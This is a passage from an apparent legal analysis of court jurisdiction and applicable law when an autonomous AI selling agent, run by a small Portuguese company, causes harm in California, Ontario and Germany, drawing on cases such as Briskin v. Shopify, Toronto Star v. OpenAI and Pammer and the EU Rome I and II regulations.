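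Shopify had argued that it operated nationwide and was "agnostic" about where its shoppers were, according to the law firm Duane Morris. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), supported this argument by requiring a "forum-specific focus", meaning that the defendant had treated the state differently from others. The larger panel overruled *Wanat*. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* quotes the new rule, under which an interactive platform expressly aims at a state if its contacts there are its "own choice" and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous", even if it seeks customers across the whole country.

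The judges treated an electronic entry as a real one, holding that Shopify's secret interception of Briskin's data was a relevant contact with California. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) calls this passage the payoff of the opinion. Shopify had argued that the contact came from Briskin's decision to use the shop. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court replied that Shopify allegedly knew from geolocation where shoppers were, either before it put tracking software on their devices or shortly afterwards.

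*Freeman*, decided on 2 March 2026, applied the rule to a foreign company. 3Commas, based in Estonia, makes software for automated cryptocurrency trading, and its customers sued in California after a data breach. Two of the three judges found jurisdiction. They relied on several facts:

- 3Commas sold subscriptions to Californians and could see its users' IP addresses.
- It worked out value added tax from those addresses or from billing addresses.
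- Its privacy policy had a section on Californian rights and mentioned no other jurisdiction's law.
- It had a contract with Cloudflare, a Californian internet company, that chose California's law and courts.

The majority accepted constructive knowledge, so it was enough if 3Commas made money from Californian customers it should have known about. The judges also found it reasonable to make 3Commas defend itself in California, because it had already agreed to do so in any dispute with Cloudflare.

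Judge Miller dissented because the customers had not alleged that they gave 3Commas a Californian billing address, or even that they used a Californian IP address instead of a VPN, which hides a user's location. He also thought that the privacy policy was weak evidence, because most online businesses have a similar section on California, and that the Cloudflare contract was unrelated to the breach. He would have let the customers rewrite their complaint, which they had drafted before *Briskin*.

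The dissent is more convincing on the privacy policy than on the addresses. A company that taxes customers by location has a good idea of where they are, and at this early stage the court had to resolve factual disputes in the customers' favour. A privacy policy is weaker evidence, especially when software writes it. If the camera agent drafted its policy from common templates, a section on California might reflect only what such templates usually contain. *Freeman* is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

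In *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, Goldman says he found *Briskin* impossible to teach. He could not explain to his students whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere, or how Shopify could avoid California courts. The panel had anticipated the first objection. It wrote, as quoted by Mondaq, that requiring a special focus would have "the perverse effect" of letting a company direct its activities at all 50 states and escape jurisdiction in each.

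That answer is a little too strong, because the company could still be sued in its home courts. It holds for small claims, though, because few people would sue overseas over one purchase or one tracking cookie. Goldman's question about avoidance is harder for Shopify, whose customers are the shops, than for a seller that ships goods and can refuse to send them to California.

Goldman also notes that on 21 January 2026 the trial court dismissed Briskin's claims because he had no factual support for what Shopify did in 2019, but allowed him to amend them. The Ninth Circuit had described Shopify's aiming as data collection "in violation of California laws", so Goldman wonders whether jurisdiction survives if there was no violation. It probably does, because courts normally decide jurisdiction on what the claimant alleges. If jurisdiction required an actual violation, a court that found none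 would have no power to rule for the defendant.

*Briskin* binds federal courts only in the western states. In *Johnson v. TheHuffingtonPost.com* (2021), the federal appeals court covering Texas would not let a Texan sue HuffPost in Texas for libel, although the site showed advertisements and sold merchandise to readers there. The site offered the same things to readers everywhere. An agent's deployer might therefore face a lawsuit in California but not in Texas for identical conduct in both states.

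### Van Breda and the OpenAI case in Canada

Ontario's courts use a test from *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), a case about a Canadian woman who became paraplegic when exercise equipment collapsed at a Cuban resort. The Supreme Court of Canada listed four facts that each create a presumption of jurisdiction in tort cases:

- The defendant lives in the province.
- The defendant carries on business there.
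- Somebody committed the tort there.
- The parties made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.

The defendant can then rebut the presumption by showing that the fact points to only a weak relationship between the dispute and the province. A court that has jurisdiction can still decline the case if another country's court is clearly more appropriate. York University's *Van Breda Revisited* (2025) discusses *Sinclair*, a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court returned to the test. A man was injured in a water taxi on holiday in Italy, and his family sued in Ontario.

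*Toronto Star v. OpenAI* (2025) is the most important application of the test to an AI company so far. Canadian news publishers accused OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that the alleged infringements happened outside Canada (JD Supra, *No Office, No Problem*). According to the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025), the Ontario Superior Court dismissed the claims against four OpenAI companies and kept those against six others.

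The judge found three of the presumptive facts. The six companies carried on business in Ontario by running a web crawler, advertising, and selling services to users there. There was a "good arguable case" that they had infringed copyright there, a low threshold because it depends largely on what the claimant alleges. There was also an arguable case that OpenAI had accepted the publishers' terms of use by scraping their sites, forming a contract. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), by the publishers' lawyers, interprets the decision as exposing foreign companies that offer services in Canada to lawsuits there, even over online conduct.

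Sookman criticises the judge for relying entirely on virtual activities, because later Supreme Court cases require a physical presence for carrying on business. The criticism is serious, but *Van Breda* left open when online trade might amount to presence, so there was some room for the judge's view. Sookman also objects that the judge did not explain how scraping a site with autonomous agents showed acceptance of its terms, which contract law requires. This objection matters more for AI agents, because they can scrape a site without any person seeing a request to agree to its terms.

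The decision settled only which court could hear the case. The judge did not decide whether the Canadian Copyright Act covers the alleged copying, and OpenAI can still argue that it does not. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's jurisdictional appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

Eleven days later, Canada's Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by authors against Meta. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), it did so because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama models in the United States. Similar claims against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The Federal Court's ruling does not bind the Ontario courts, but it shows that a court can have full power over a defendant and still find that the statute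 in the claim does not cover what the defendant did abroad.

### Selling to consumers in the EU

Under Brussels Ia, a consumer can sue a business in the consumer's home country if the business "directs" its commercial activities there and the contract falls within those activities. The leading judgment, *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), combined two disputes. Peter Pammer, an Austrian, had booked a freighter voyage with a German company and wanted his money back because the ship did not match its description. The Alpenhof, an Austrian hotel, was suing a German guest who had left without paying.

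The CJEU held that a business directs activities at a country only if evidence from before the contract shows that it envisaged selling to consumers there. A website that people in the country can open is not enough, and the court gave little weight to whether the site is interactive, the main question in *Zippo*. Naming the country is the clearest evidence. Otherwise, national courts look at a list of indicators, and an agent's files would contain evidence of most of them.

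| Indicator in *Pammer and Alpenhof* | Evidence to look for in an agent's run |
|---|---|
| The activity is international by nature | Delivery options and past parcels |
| A language or currency not usual in the seller's country | Listings and messages to buyers |
| A telephone number with an international code | Seller profile |
| Paid search listings to reach consumers in other countries | Advertising bills and account settings |
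| A web address ending in another country's code, or a neutral one such as ".com" | Domain registration |
| References to customers from several countries | Reviews and sales pages |
| Directions from other countries to the seller's premises | Usually none for mail order |

The list is not complete, and no single item is decisive. An email address alone is not enough, and neither is the seller's own language or currency, so prices in euros are useless as evidence against a Portuguese company selling to Germans. German-language listings would be much stronger evidence. But an agent can now write them for almost nothing, so they are less reliable evidence of a business decision than they were in 2010, when somebody usually had to pay a translator.

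### When the agent picks the country

No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's choice of where to act counts as its deployer's own contact with that place. The answer has to be inferred from cases about people, cars and simpler software.

The best precedent for Ana's company is *Hanson v. Denckla* (1958). Dora Donner set up a trust with a Delaware bank while living in Pennsylvania, and later moved to Florida. After her death, her family fought over the money in a Florida court. The US Supreme Court held that Florida had no power over the Delaware trustee, because the "unilateral activity" of somebody who has a relationship with the defendant cannot create the defendant's contact with a state. Ana's company would argue that it is in the trustee's position, because it stayed in Lisbon and the AI agent made the contact with California.

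But Donner moved for her own reasons, and the trustee could not tell her where to live. The camera agent was doing the company's business with the company's money, and the company could easily have forbidden sales to California. The Supreme Court later described the rule as concerning "another party or a third person" in *Helicopteros v. Hall* (1984), and an AI agent is neither. *Hanson* is therefore a poor fit, but the defendant must still have acted purposefully for the claimant to succeed on this point.

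#### Imputing the agent's contacts

Courts regularly count a human representative's actions in a state as contacts of the company that sent the representative. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court noted that a company can establish a connection with a state "by directing its agents or distributors to take action there". This is hard to apply to Ana's company because, unlike a manager who sends a salesman to California, it did not send its agent to any particular place.

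Treating the agent as an instrument, as the Hamm court treated Aesthetify's chatbot, makes the argument stronger, because an instrument's contacts are its user's contacts. Courts already seem to treat crawlers this way. In *Equustek*, a Canadian case that the *Toronto Star* judge followed, Google's crawler gathered information in British Columbia that Google used to sell services there. Software selects most of the pages such a crawler visits, but the courts treated the crawling as Google's and OpenAI's own activity. Neither company seems to have argued that its crawler chose the pages, so these cases support attributing software's actions to its user but don't quite decide the point.

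Imputing the agent's conduct to the company also does not impute a purpose to it. The camera agent's logs may contain a line such as "Californian buyers pay more for this lens", which would be excellent evidence of aiming if an employee had written it. A court that treats the line as the company's reasoning goes further than Hamm. It is safer to use the line as evidence of what the agent did, and to look for the company's purpose in its instructions, its settings and what the company did after the sales began.

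#### Foreseeability

In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that a state's courts cannot hear a case against a seller merely because the seller could foresee its product reaching the state. A New York dealer had sold an Audi to a family who later had an accident in Oklahoma. The dealer could foresee such a trip because cars are mobile, but its own conduct and connection with Oklahoma also had to give it reason to expect a lawsuit there. A claimant could face the same objection when arguing that anyone who lets an agent sell online should expect it to reach California.

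The facts of *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) are closer to those of an agent given an open-ended instruction. An English manufacturer used a distributor to sell metal-shearing machines anywhere in the United States, and the distributor, much like the camera agent, chose the state. One of the machines injured a worker in New Jersey. The Court held that New Jersey had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, though no single opinion had a majority.

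The comparison with *McIntyre* should worry claimants, but the distributor in that case was a separate company, unlike the agent, and at most four machines had reached New Jersey, compared with 300 cameras in California. Two judges whose votes decided the case relied on the small number of sales. *McIntyre* might well protect a deployer whose agent sold one camera in a state, but it is much less likely to do so if the agent kept selling there for months.

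#### Knowledge from location logs

The records of an agent's run are probably a claimant's best evidence. Every sale has a delivery address, so Ana's company had a list of Californian customers whether or not anyone opened it. Under *Briskin* and *Freeman*, constructive knowledge can be enough when the company also makes money from those customers. Relying on constructive knowledge avoids the harder question of whether the company "knew" whatever the agent had read.

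The company would cite *Walden*, where the officer won even though he knew about the gamblers' connections with Nevada. But he did nothing in Nevada, while the camera agent sent goods to California and collected data from devices there. Knowledge is only part of the test, and the company must also have directed some conduct at the state.

Timing also matters. When the first Californian order arrived, the company might not have known about it. By the fiftieth, it had received plenty of money from California and had not told the agent to stop. A court could treat that silence as acceptance of the agent's choice. That is an inference, but it fits *Briskin*'s language well, because a company that could exclude a place and does not has made something close to its "own choice".

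IP addresses are weaker evidence, so a careful claimant would say in the complaint where they were, which device they used and what the agent's owner could see.

#### Profit

Keeping the proceeds makes it harder for the company to dismiss the sales as somebody else's business, but profit alone does not establish jurisdiction. *World-Wide Volkswagen* rejected reliance on income that does not come from a relevant contact with the state, so an argument from profit alone is circular. The proceeds are mainly useful as evidence that the company knew about its customers and benefited from leaving the agent alone. They do not help with the accusation against the Munich dealer, because that accusation may have earned the company nothing.

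#### Continuing remote updates

The New York dealer lost control of the Audi when it sold the car, but an AI agent's deployer can usually change the agent's instructions every day, and the developer can replace the model behind it. A claimant could argue that this continuing control makes each new sale the deployer's own contact with the forum rather than a distant result of launching the agent.

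This works best when the deployer sends an instruction about a particular place. If Ana's company had told the agent to add Californian sales tax, the company could hardly deny knowing about California. A general security patch proves very little. The camera agent's updates also went to a server in Virginia, so they never entered California.

A court's jurisdiction over a developer may depend on where the software runs. Updates to a program on the user's own computer, such as Perplexity's Comet browser, reach the user's state, and a subscription creates continuing obligations to that user. But the claim must also relate to those contacts. A Californian's complaint that an update made the assistant spend too much clearly does, but the Munich dealer's claim would not.

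#### The better answer

A deployer who gives an agent an open-ended instruction should usually be treated as accepting every place the agent can reach, once the deployer knows or should know which places those are. Deployers can avoid this by excluding countries or checking addresses, which is easier for them than suing abroad is for a buyer. The closest support is in *Pammer*, where Pammer used a website that belonged to an intermediary, not to the shipping company. The CJEU held that the company could still be directing its activities at Austria, since the intermediary acted on its behalf. The national court had to find out whether the company knew, or should have known, that the intermediary's business was international.

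The analogy is imperfect because an AI agent is not an intermediary company, but the question is still the right one to ask. It also leads to a sensible result when an agent disobeys. Suppose Ana's company had limited sales to the EU, but the agent sold a camera in California anyway. The company should have a good defence for that sale, but a much weaker defence if it ignored the next 50 sales there.

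### The camera agent in California, Ontario and Germany

These results assume that the claim concerns events before Ana's company dissolved in May 2026 and that the company still exists when the suit is filed. Suing after the dissolution raises additional problems.

In California, the company has a weak position against buyers. All of the agent's American sales went there, so the run even has the "forum-specific focus" that *Wanat* used to require, although no person intended it. A buyer's claim arises directly from one of those sales. The company could argue that defending a case in California is an unreasonable burden on a business with one owner. It has no equivalent of 3Commas's contract with Cloudflare to make California more familiar, and its own server contract might only do that, slightly, for Virginia. A court would probably still hear the case, given the state's interest in protecting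 300 local buyers.

Visitors who bought nothing have a somewhat harder case to make. The collection of their data resembles *Briskin*, but there may be no delivery address to show where they were, and the claim depends on what the company should have learned from their IP addresses. They could also argue under *Ford* that the collection relates to the camera business in California, particularly if the agent used the data to find buyers.

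The Munich dealer could not use those 300 sales to sue in California. The accusation concerned a German business and caused harm in Germany, so it has no real connection with the company's Californian trade. The claim would therefore fail at the second step, however purposeful the sales were.

In **Ontario**, the agent's choice matters less, because most of the *Van Breda* factors do not depend on anyone's purpose. If the agent described a broken camera as working and a buyer in Toronto relied on that description, the buyer has a good argument that the company committed a misrepresentation in Ontario. The 200 sales also help show that the company carried on business there, but only if other courts accept *Toronto Star*'s broad view of virtual activity.

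The contract factor is less dependable because where the contract was made depends on who accepted whose offer. As in *Entores*, Canadian courts generally treat an online contract as made where the person who made the offer receives the acceptance. If the buyer accepts the agent's offer with a click, the contract may have been made outside Ontario. If the buyer places an order and the agent's confirmation accepts it, the contract was probably made in Ontario. The buyer should therefore keep the confirmation email and also rely on the misrepresentation. The company could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that no human chose Ontario, but it would be hard to call the relationship weak when the buyer, the camera and the loss are all in the province.

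In Germany, the dealer does not need to prove targeting, because German courts can hear the case on the basis that the dealer's centre of interests is there. Camera shops that bought for their business can usually rely on the place of delivery. Targeting matters mainly for private buyers who want to sue at home. They should be able to if the agent wrote German listings or paid for advertisements to German consumers, and the court attributes those acts to the company.

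If it used only English listings on a worldwide marketplace, early buyers will have difficulty proving that the company directed its business at Germany, because the evidence must predate their own purchase and the company may have had no German customers by then. A buyer who ordered after 200 parcels had gone to Germany can use those earlier sales to show what the company should have known. Two Germans with the same broken camera could therefore have different rights to sue at home, depending on when each of them bought it.

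## Deciding which country's private law applies

Courts apply foreign law partly out of fairness to people who relied on the rules of the place where they live or do business. Applying foreign law also limits forum shopping, because a claimant gains less from choosing a favorable court if every court would apply the same law. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) counts reduced forum shopping among the main benefits of common EU rules.

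Applying foreign law can be expensive. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), 49% of the people consulted for a 2021 study said that courts had trouble establishing the content of foreign law. In most EU countries the judge has to establish it, often with help from ministries or experts. In Malta and Spain the interested party has to prove it, and the court applies its own law if that party fails. An expert opinion on the law of Ontario could easily cost more than a €700 camera, so both sides in a small case may prefer the court's own law.

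### Torts under Rome II

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use the Rome II Regulation to choose the law for most torts. They must apply the law it selects even if that law comes from outside the EU. California and Ontario each count as a country for this purpose. The selected law covers most of the dispute, including who is liable, how much they owe and how long the victim has to sue. A court can refuse to apply a foreign rule only if the result would clearly conflict with its own public policy, as excessive punitive damages might.

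Under Rome II's general rule, which decided *Wunner*, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the defendant acted. England kept a version of Rome II after leaving the EU, so an English judge would probably apply English law to the camera agent's logins after the marketplace's ban.

If the defendant and the victim both habitually resided in the same country when the damage occurred, that country's law applies instead. If the agent wipes the laptop of a photographer who lives in Porto and is spending a week in Berlin, the damage occurs in Germany, but Portuguese law applies because the photographer and Ana's company both habitually reside in Portugal.

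A judge can depart from either result if the tort is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, for example because the parties already had a contract. Courts should rarely use this exception, but two experts in the 2021 study reported a few cases in which courts seemed to have used it to avoid foreign law. A separate rule covers claims about dealings before a contract, such as a false description of a camera, and normally applies the law that governs the contract.

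Defective products also have a separate rule. A shared home still comes first. Otherwise the court takes the first of these laws that fits:

1. the law of the victim's habitual residence, if the product was on the market there
2. the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product, if it was on the market there
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on the market there

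A producer who could not reasonably have foreseen sales of that type of product in the country whose law would otherwise apply can rely on the law of its home country. The exception for a manifestly closer connection also applies to products.

This rule matters for claims against the agent's developer. Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, interprets "product" in the rule in line with the EU Product Liability Directive, so the term would now include AI systems. Seven EU countries, including France and Spain, instead apply a 1973 Hague convention, and it is unclear whether that convention covers software.

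Henckel also considers an AI that decides by itself to market a product in a new country. She thinks the manufacturer may still have foreseen this, because AI systems operate globally and their makers can limit them by language or location. Fossati, in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, adds that software anyone can download is arguably on the market everywhere. Its developer will then rarely be able to prove that marketing in a particular country was unforeseeable, so the victim's home law will nearly always apply. For this reason, Fossati finds the present rules too favourable to victims.

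### The gap for defamation and privacy

Rome II does not cover violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation, because EU lawmakers could not agree on a connecting factor. Each country's courts therefore apply their own rules, which differ considerably. This exclusion affects the accusation against the Munich dealer and probably the Californian browsing data, if visitors sue in Lisbon.

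In Germany, Article 40 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code applies the law of the place where the defendant acted, unless the victim demands the law of the place where the result occurred. For the accusation, the defendant probably acted in Lisbon and the result occurred in Germany, so the dealer can choose German law. The Federal Court of Justice applied Article 40 this way in its 2013 *Autocomplete* decision, about automatic Google search suggestions that linked a German businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud".

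The dealer must make the choice before the end of the first hearing or of the written preliminary stage. German courts may infer the choice when a claimant argues the case under German law, but a careful lawyer will state it in the complaint. Otherwise, a court in Munich could apply Portuguese law to the dealer's claim.

If German law were harsher than Portuguese law, Ana's company could also ask the court not to apply the stricter requirements. In *eDate*, the CJEU held that an online service provider from another EU country must not face stricter requirements than under its home law, within the area that the E-Commerce Directive covers and subject to exceptions. But the company would first have to show that posting an accusation on somebody else's website was part of an online service it provided, which seems doubtful.

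Because both businesses sell cameras, the dealer can avoid some of this by also suing for unfair competition, which Rome II covers. If the act harms only one competitor, the general rule on damage applies, so German law applies without the dealer having to choose it.

### Two car accidents in Canada

Ontario courts apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this rule in *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994). A boy from British Columbia was hurt in Saskatchewan while riding in his father's car, and years later he sued his father and the other driver in British Columbia. Saskatchewan's law was much less generous to passengers, and its deadline for suing had passed. The Court still applied Saskatchewan's law, including the deadline, because it wanted a predictable rule. It left room for exceptions in international cases where the rule would cause injustice.

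New York's highest court had decided a similar case the other way in *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963). A New Yorker was hurt in Ontario in a car that a friend from New York was driving. Ontario law at the time barred passengers from suing their driver. The court applied New York law because the people, the car and its insurance all came from New York, and Ontario had little interest in whether one New Yorker compensated another. Rome II's rule for parties who live in the same place would lead to the same result.

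The "most significant relationship" test, now the most common American approach, builds on this reasoning. Judges consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centred. They weigh these contacts in light of the policies behind the competing laws. The test suits an AI agent's run fairly well, because a judge can give the server in Virginia almost no weight. But its results are hard to predict, which makes it harder for a small company to work out in advance which rules its agent should follow.

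The Canadian rule is easier to apply once the court has decided where the wrong occurred. Under that rule, Ontario law governs the claim of the misled buyer in Toronto.

### Sales to shops and consumers

For contracts, EU courts use *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I. If the parties have not chosen a law, sales of goods and service contracts normally fall under the law of the country where the seller or service provider has its habitual residence. Portuguese law is therefore the default for the camera agent's sales to businesses.

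The UN convention on international sales of goods (CISG) partly displaces national law. It applies automatically to sales between businesses in different member countries, including Portugal, Germany and Canada, unless the businesses exclude it. A Munich camera shop that received broken stock would sue under the CISG, and Portuguese law would govern any issues the convention doesn't settle. The CISG generally does not cover goods bought for personal use.

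Private buyers get the law of the country where they live under Article 6 of Rome I if the seller does business in that country or directs its business there, and the contract falls within that business. Essentially the same test decides whether they can sue at home, so the same evidence counts for both. If the company did not direct its business at Germany, Portuguese law applies to the private sales too.

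Some buyers now use their own shopping agents, which may find a seller without seeing any of its German advertising. These buyers should still keep their protection. In *Emrek* (2013), a German bought a used car from a French dealer just across the border after hearing about the business from acquaintances. The CJEU held that the seller's efforts to reach German customers need not have caused the purchase.

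### Clauses that software accepts

A seller can name a law and a court in its terms, but EU consumers keep the mandatory protection of their home law if the seller directed its business at their country. In *VKI v Amazon* (2016), the CJEU held that a clause choosing Luxembourg law is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only that law applies. An agent that copies its terms from a template could easily include the same kind of clause. A clause naming a court is even less useful against EU consumers, because it generally binds them only if they agree to it after the dispute has begun or if it gives them additional courts to choose from.

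Canadian courts can also refuse to enforce a clause that dictates where a consumer must sue. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let a woman sue Facebook over privacy in British Columbia, although Facebook's terms required her to sue in California.

Between businesses, a click is usually enough to accept a clause choosing which court hears disputes. In *El Majdoub* (2015), a car dealer had accepted a website's terms, including such a clause, by ticking a box. The CJEU held that the clause met the requirement of written form because the dealer could save and print the terms before the purchase. It did not require proof that he had read them.

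That reasoning extends naturally to agents, which can store a copy of every page they accept. Consent is the harder issue. If only the seller uses an agent, its human customer accepts the terms in the ordinary way, and the seller cannot escape its own clause by arguing that software wrote it. If the buyer's agent clicks to accept, a court must first attribute the click to the buyer. The law named in the clause then normally determines whether the parties agreed to the clause. Under Rome I, however, a party can rely on its home country's law to show that it did not consent, if it would be unreasonable to judge its conduct under the chosen law.

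The American case *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) gives some guidance. Verio's search robot queried a database of website owners every day, and each answer came with terms of use. Verio admitted that it knew the terms, and a federal appeals court held that it could not keep taking the data while rejecting the terms. A deployer who knows which terms its agent keeps accepting is in much the same position.

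The case is less helpful if no person ever saw the terms. A business that authorises an agent to trade should still be bound by ordinary clauses, as it would be if an employee had accepted them without reading. But a court could refuse to enforce a clause that sends disputes to a country with no link to either side if the other party should have known that the business would not expect it. UNCITRAL's Model Law takes a similar approach to absurd prices.

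Two agents may also exchange terms that name different laws. Rome I has no specific rule for this. Under the HCCH's non-binding 2015 principles on commercial contracts, the court checks which side's terms would prevail under each of the two laws. If the same terms prevail under both, the law named in those terms applies. Otherwise the parties have chosen no law, and the default rule applies.

Choice-of-law clauses have less effect on tort claims. Under Rome II, a choice of law made before the harm occurs is valid only if all parties are in business and have freely negotiated it. Terms that an agent accepts with one click hardly meet that standard. The choice of law in the English marketplace's terms could therefore apply to a contract claim but not directly to a tort claim over the same logins, though the contract might still lead a judge to apply the same law to both.

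### When something changes during the run

The regulations deal with most changes by fixing a date. Rome II uses where the parties live when the damage occurs, and Rome I uses where the seller lives when the parties conclude the contract. The sale of Ana's camera to a German shop in March 2026 therefore stays under the same law after she moves to Brazil in May.

Moving the server again does not change which law applies. Most existing rules do not depend on where the AI system is, which Henckel considers the main reason they cope well with AI. Moving into a new market does make a difference. If the agent started selling to Austrian consumers in July, Austrian law could govern those sales, while earlier German sales would be unaffected.

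The applicable law can change when the owner moves. Rome I and Rome II both define a company's habitual residence as its place of central administration. If Ana had moved to Brazil in January and kept running the company from there, its central administration would arguably have moved with her. New sales to businesses could then have fallen under Brazilian law, even though the company was still registered in Lisbon. The Lisbon courts would still have had jurisdiction, because under Brussels Ia a company is also domiciled where it has its registered office.

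Neither regulation specifies which residence counts once the seller no longer exists. The rule on damage is less affected by this gap because it depends on where the victim suffers harm.

A wrong can continue while the facts that determine the governing law change, as when the agent tracks a visitor who moves from California to Oregon halfway through. A court could apply each state's law to its own period, or use a flexible test to apply one law to the whole claim. Splitting the period is more precise, but hardly worth the effort for a few months of browsing data.

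The CJEU came closest to applying one law to a long campaign in *Nintendo* (2017), which concerned a French company that made accessories for Nintendo's Wii console and sold them in several countries. According to the European Commission's staff, the court required an overall assessment of the defendant's conduct, rather than of each infringement separately, to find the event that gave rise to the damage. For the camera agent, that approach would probably place the event in Lisbon and apply Portuguese law to the whole run.

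But the rule interpreted in *Nintendo* is a special one for intellectual property rights that cover the whole EU, and it depends on the defendant's conduct, while Rome II's general rule depends on where the damage occurs. In a collective action, the court must locate each victim's damage separately and may have to apply several laws. Some EU governments suggested dividing such cases into batches, one for each law. The parties can also agree on a single law after the harm has occurred, and may well do so to save money. No existing rule imposes one law on the whole run, and it would be odd if the dealer's rights depended on which law governed a stranger's camera.

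### The laws for the camera agent

The results below assume that Ana's company still exists and that its terms contain no valid choice of law.

| Claim | Court | Law that probably applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private German buyer, broken camera | Germany or Lisbon | German law if the company directed its business at Germany, otherwise Portuguese law |
| German camera shop, broken camera | Germany or Lisbon | CISG, with Portuguese law for the gaps |
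| Californian visitor, browsing data | California | Californian law |
| Californian visitor, browsing data | Lisbon | Portuguese law, or Californian law if only that makes the company liable |
| Munich dealer, defamation | Munich | German law if the dealer chooses it in time, otherwise Portuguese law |
| Munich dealer, unfair competition | Munich or Lisbon | German law |

Instead of the most significant relationship test, California courts ask whether the competing laws differ, whether each state has a real interest in applying its own, and which state's interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. The court in *Kearney* used this test to apply California law to the recorded telephone calls, but it refused damages for past calls because the brokerage might reasonably have relied on Georgia law. Ana's company would struggle to make a similar reliance argument because the EU's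 data protection rules are also strict.

The fourth row follows from Portugal's Civil Code, which generally applies the law of the place where the main activity that caused the harm occurred. A judge instead applies the law of the place of harm if only that law makes the defendant liable and the defendant should have foreseen harm there. Portuguese courts could treat privacy differently, because the code has a separate provision on personality rights. The same rules would apply if the dealer sued for defamation in Lisbon.

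### Whether AI needs its own rule

The European Commission's report on Rome II has a short section on AI. Most EU governments told the Commission that they had little practical experience of choice-of-law problems involving AI, and some objected that Rome II is deliberately neutral about technology. The Commission concluded that "the time may not yet be ripe" for AI-specific rules. Fossati finds this unsatisfactory because the EU has just adopted a framework of other AI laws. Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, also sees a risk of uneven enforcement unless lawmakers align AI regulation with the rules on applicable law.

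The European Parliament's draft regulation of 2020 would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm on EU territory. Operators of other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault, and the law of the EU country where the harm occurred would have set the deadline for claims and the amount of compensation.

Von Hein (2020) argues in *Forward to the Past* that the draft ignored most of what Rome II had achieved. The draft had no exception for parties with a shared home or for a manifestly closer connection, and it barred the parties from agreeing to limit the operator's liability. It could also treat a travelling consumer worse than Rome II's rule on products does, because the place of an accident may be unconnected to the victim's home or to where the victim got the product. He compares the approach to American conflict-of-laws thinking of the 1930s.

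He is right about the missing exceptions. The draft would not have helped the buyers in Ontario, but it had one advantage for someone like the Munich dealer, because it covered serious immaterial harm that led to a provable economic loss. That arguably includes some of the defamation cases that Rome II leaves out.

Fossati proposes applying the law of the victim's home unless the developer proves that it did not intend to market the AI system there. Courts would judge that intention by the *Pammer* indicators. This test would work for a developer who sells software, but it would be a mistake for a deployer whose agent picks its own markets, because the deployer could avoid the victim's law by giving the agent vague instructions. As with jurisdiction, a better test is what the deployer should have known.

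If the law of the deployer's home country applied, a small company could learn it before starting. Rome I already applies the seller's home law to sales between businesses, where the buyer can negotiate or go elsewhere. Strangers like the dealer can do neither, and they would bear the risk that a deployer chooses a home country with weak rules. Rome II gives deployers more limited protection. When a court judges the defendant's conduct, it takes into account, where appropriate, the safety rules in force at the place and time of the event that led to liability.

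*Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets* (Pathak, 2026) would base liability on "demonstrable control" instead of territory. Control is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but it is a poor way to choose which country's law applies, because it may not identify any country once the deployer has left.

The HCCH secretariat's idea of looking to the core developers makes some sense for DAOs, because the people who write a DAO's code often shape how it operates. The developer of the camera agent's software has no comparable role in selling cameras. Since many agents run on models from a few companies, this rule would also put a large share of the world's disputes about AI agents under the laws of California and China, regardless of who deployed the agents or who was harmed. The rule's one strength is that the developer can usually still be found when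 the deployer has disappeared.

Lawmakers could instead assign each agent a law through registration, much as a ship is subject to the law of its flag state. That law would stay the same if the agent's server or owner changed. But deployers would have an incentive to register wherever the rules were weakest, as shipowners have done, and the agents that cause the most trouble would probably not be registered. Registration would work better for an agent's internal affairs, such as who may give it instructions or shut it down. Similarly, the law of the place of incorporation usually governs relations between a company and its shareholders, but a Delaware company that defames someone in Munich cannot always rely on Delaware law.

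Filling the gap for defamation and privacy would help more than any of these. The Commission sees "a critical mass of arguments" for considering it. In 2012 the European Parliament proposed applying the law of the country where the most significant part of the damage occurred, or the defendant's home law if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen substantial consequences there. The Munich dealer could then expect courts in both Lisbon and Munich to apply German law. To avoid German law, Ana's company would have to explain why it could not reasonably have foreseen substantial consequences in Germany, even though its own agent had picked out a dealer in Munich.

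## Deciding which regulators and prosecutors may act

Unlike civil courts, regulators and prosecutors apply only their own state's law, which in EU member states includes EU law. In public law, each state therefore considers only whether its own rules cover the conduct. If several states decide that theirs do, all of them may act.

A long agent run is therefore riskier for a deployer than the private-law rules suggest. The camera agent's work in a single evening could fall under EU data protection law, American computer-crime law and English criminal law, and complying with one of them is not normally a defence under the others.

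Even when a state's law covers the conduct, regulators and prosecutors still have to prove a breach, and many crimes require a guilty mind. An agent's act can easily fall under a country's law without any human having committed an offence there.

### Output used in the EU

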